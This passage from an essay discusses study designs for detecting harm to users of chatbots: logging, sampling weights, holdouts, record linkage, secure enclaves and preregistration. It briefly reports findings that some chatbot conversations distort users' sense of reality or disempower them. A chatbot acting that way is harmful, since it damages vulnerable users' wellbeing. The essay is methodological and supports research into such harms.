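Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In an intensive care unit in Bern, 223,840 records from 212 patients showed that 16.5% of an AI system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending those early alarms. The records also revealed a fault that staff couldn't see, in which the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test became older, even when the patient was about to deteriorate.

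These findings about the model are useful, but the format doesn't remove confounding. The team also found that laboratory tests became more frequent after alarms. Alarms may prompt doctors to order tests, but patients who set off alarms are also sicker and would need more tests anyway.

Storage is another problem. The largest pilot, in New York, produced 2.9 million records in eight months, while ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. MedLog allows providers to keep more records where the risk is higher, but requires them to store each record's probability of being kept. Suppose a company keeps every distressed conversation and 1% of the rest. If 0.1% of all conversations are distressed, they will make up 9% of its archive. Inverse probability weighting can recover the true share only if the company recorded those probabilities. Deleting ordinary conversations quickly would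 also make case-control studies impossible, because researchers need the earlier logs of people who stayed well.

A company that wants to measure the effect of an update should also keep a randomised holdout, a group of users chosen at random to stay on the old version for some months. The company will want a small holdout so that nearly everyone gets the new version, but a small holdout requires more data. Detecting a 20% rise in the risk of a rare event takes about 940 events if half of the users are in the holdout, and about 24,000 if only 1% are.

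### What privacy costs

Aggregate queries, the method in Anthropic's pilot, protect privacy well but provide less detail. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it planned to release, and the team identified nobody. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality. If two versions of a model each supplied half of the sample, one version's rate would have to be about 50% higher than the other's for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Splitting the 190 by age or topic could leave groups below the minimum size, which Anthropic's system would remove, and Anthropic plans to raise that minimum substantially.

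The Center for Humane Technology suggests the FDA's Sentinel system as a template. Researchers send it questions about the safety of medicines, and hospitals and insurers return answers without releasing patients' records. This works because the same insurer often knows which drug a patient took and what happened next, whereas no single organisation has records of both a person's chatbot use and what happened to them afterwards.

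A third party could link the logs to health records. The company and the health service would each send it coded identities, which it would match and then remove before anyone analysed the data. If the study requires consent and only 20% of users agree, confidence intervals become about 2.2 times as wide (√5), and the users who agree may differ from the rest. If matching errors give 10% of users a random stranger's health record, a true difference in risk looks 10% smaller, and the study needs about 23% more people to detect it (1 / 0.9²).

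Researchers could then study the linked records in a secure enclave, a computer system from which they can take only approved results. This preserves nearly all the statistical power, because the analysis still uses individual records, but vetting researchers and checking their results takes time. The Center's other example, UK Biobank, follows half a million volunteers. At the usual rate, that many adults would have about 130 new cases of psychotic disorder a year. Collecting the 940 cases needed to detect a 20% increase would take seven years, so several countries would have to pool their data.

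Anthropic's approach rules out such linkage for the data it releases, because one of its tests of anonymity is that nobody can match the data to other information about the same person. That rule is sensible for public data, but a study of harm needs the linkage, which must be done privately and with users' permission.

### Preventing selective reporting

Even accurate studies can mislead if companies choose which ones to publish. Suppose a chatbot makes people lonelier, and its maker runs ten studies, each with a 50% chance of detecting this. About five will detect the harm. If the company publishes only the others, readers will see only studies with no significant effect. Critics can mislead people too. If someone tests a harmless chatbot against 20 unrelated outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

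Registering a protocol that specifies the outcome, adjustments and analysis beforehand makes both tricks easier to spot. Registration is less reliable for existing data, because an analyst may have looked at the results first. A third party that links logs to health records could prevent this by withholding the outcomes until the researchers have registered their protocol.

Independent analysts help most when they can choose the question and see the individual records. If a company defines "distress", selects the conversations and supplies only totals, independent analysts can repeat its mistakes without knowing it. Having two teams analyse the same linked data would show how much the answer depends on choices such as which confounders to adjust for.

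Research funded by a company can still be informative. The manufacturers of varenicline ran the EAGLES trial, but the FDA required it, and blinding made it harder for them to influence the result. Companies also publish some findings that reflect badly on them, as Anthropic did when it reported that disempowering conversations had become more common. Such disclosures are a reason to take the published work seriously, but they don't show how much remains unpublished.

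A right to publish, like the one in Anthropic's agreements, protects researchers who want to report an unwelcome result, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report a dull or inconvenient one. A funder could require every grantee to register a protocol and post the results within a year of finishing, whatever they are. OpenAI could add that condition to its next round of grants at almost no cost, and regulators could apply the same rule to companies' own experiments on their users' well-being.
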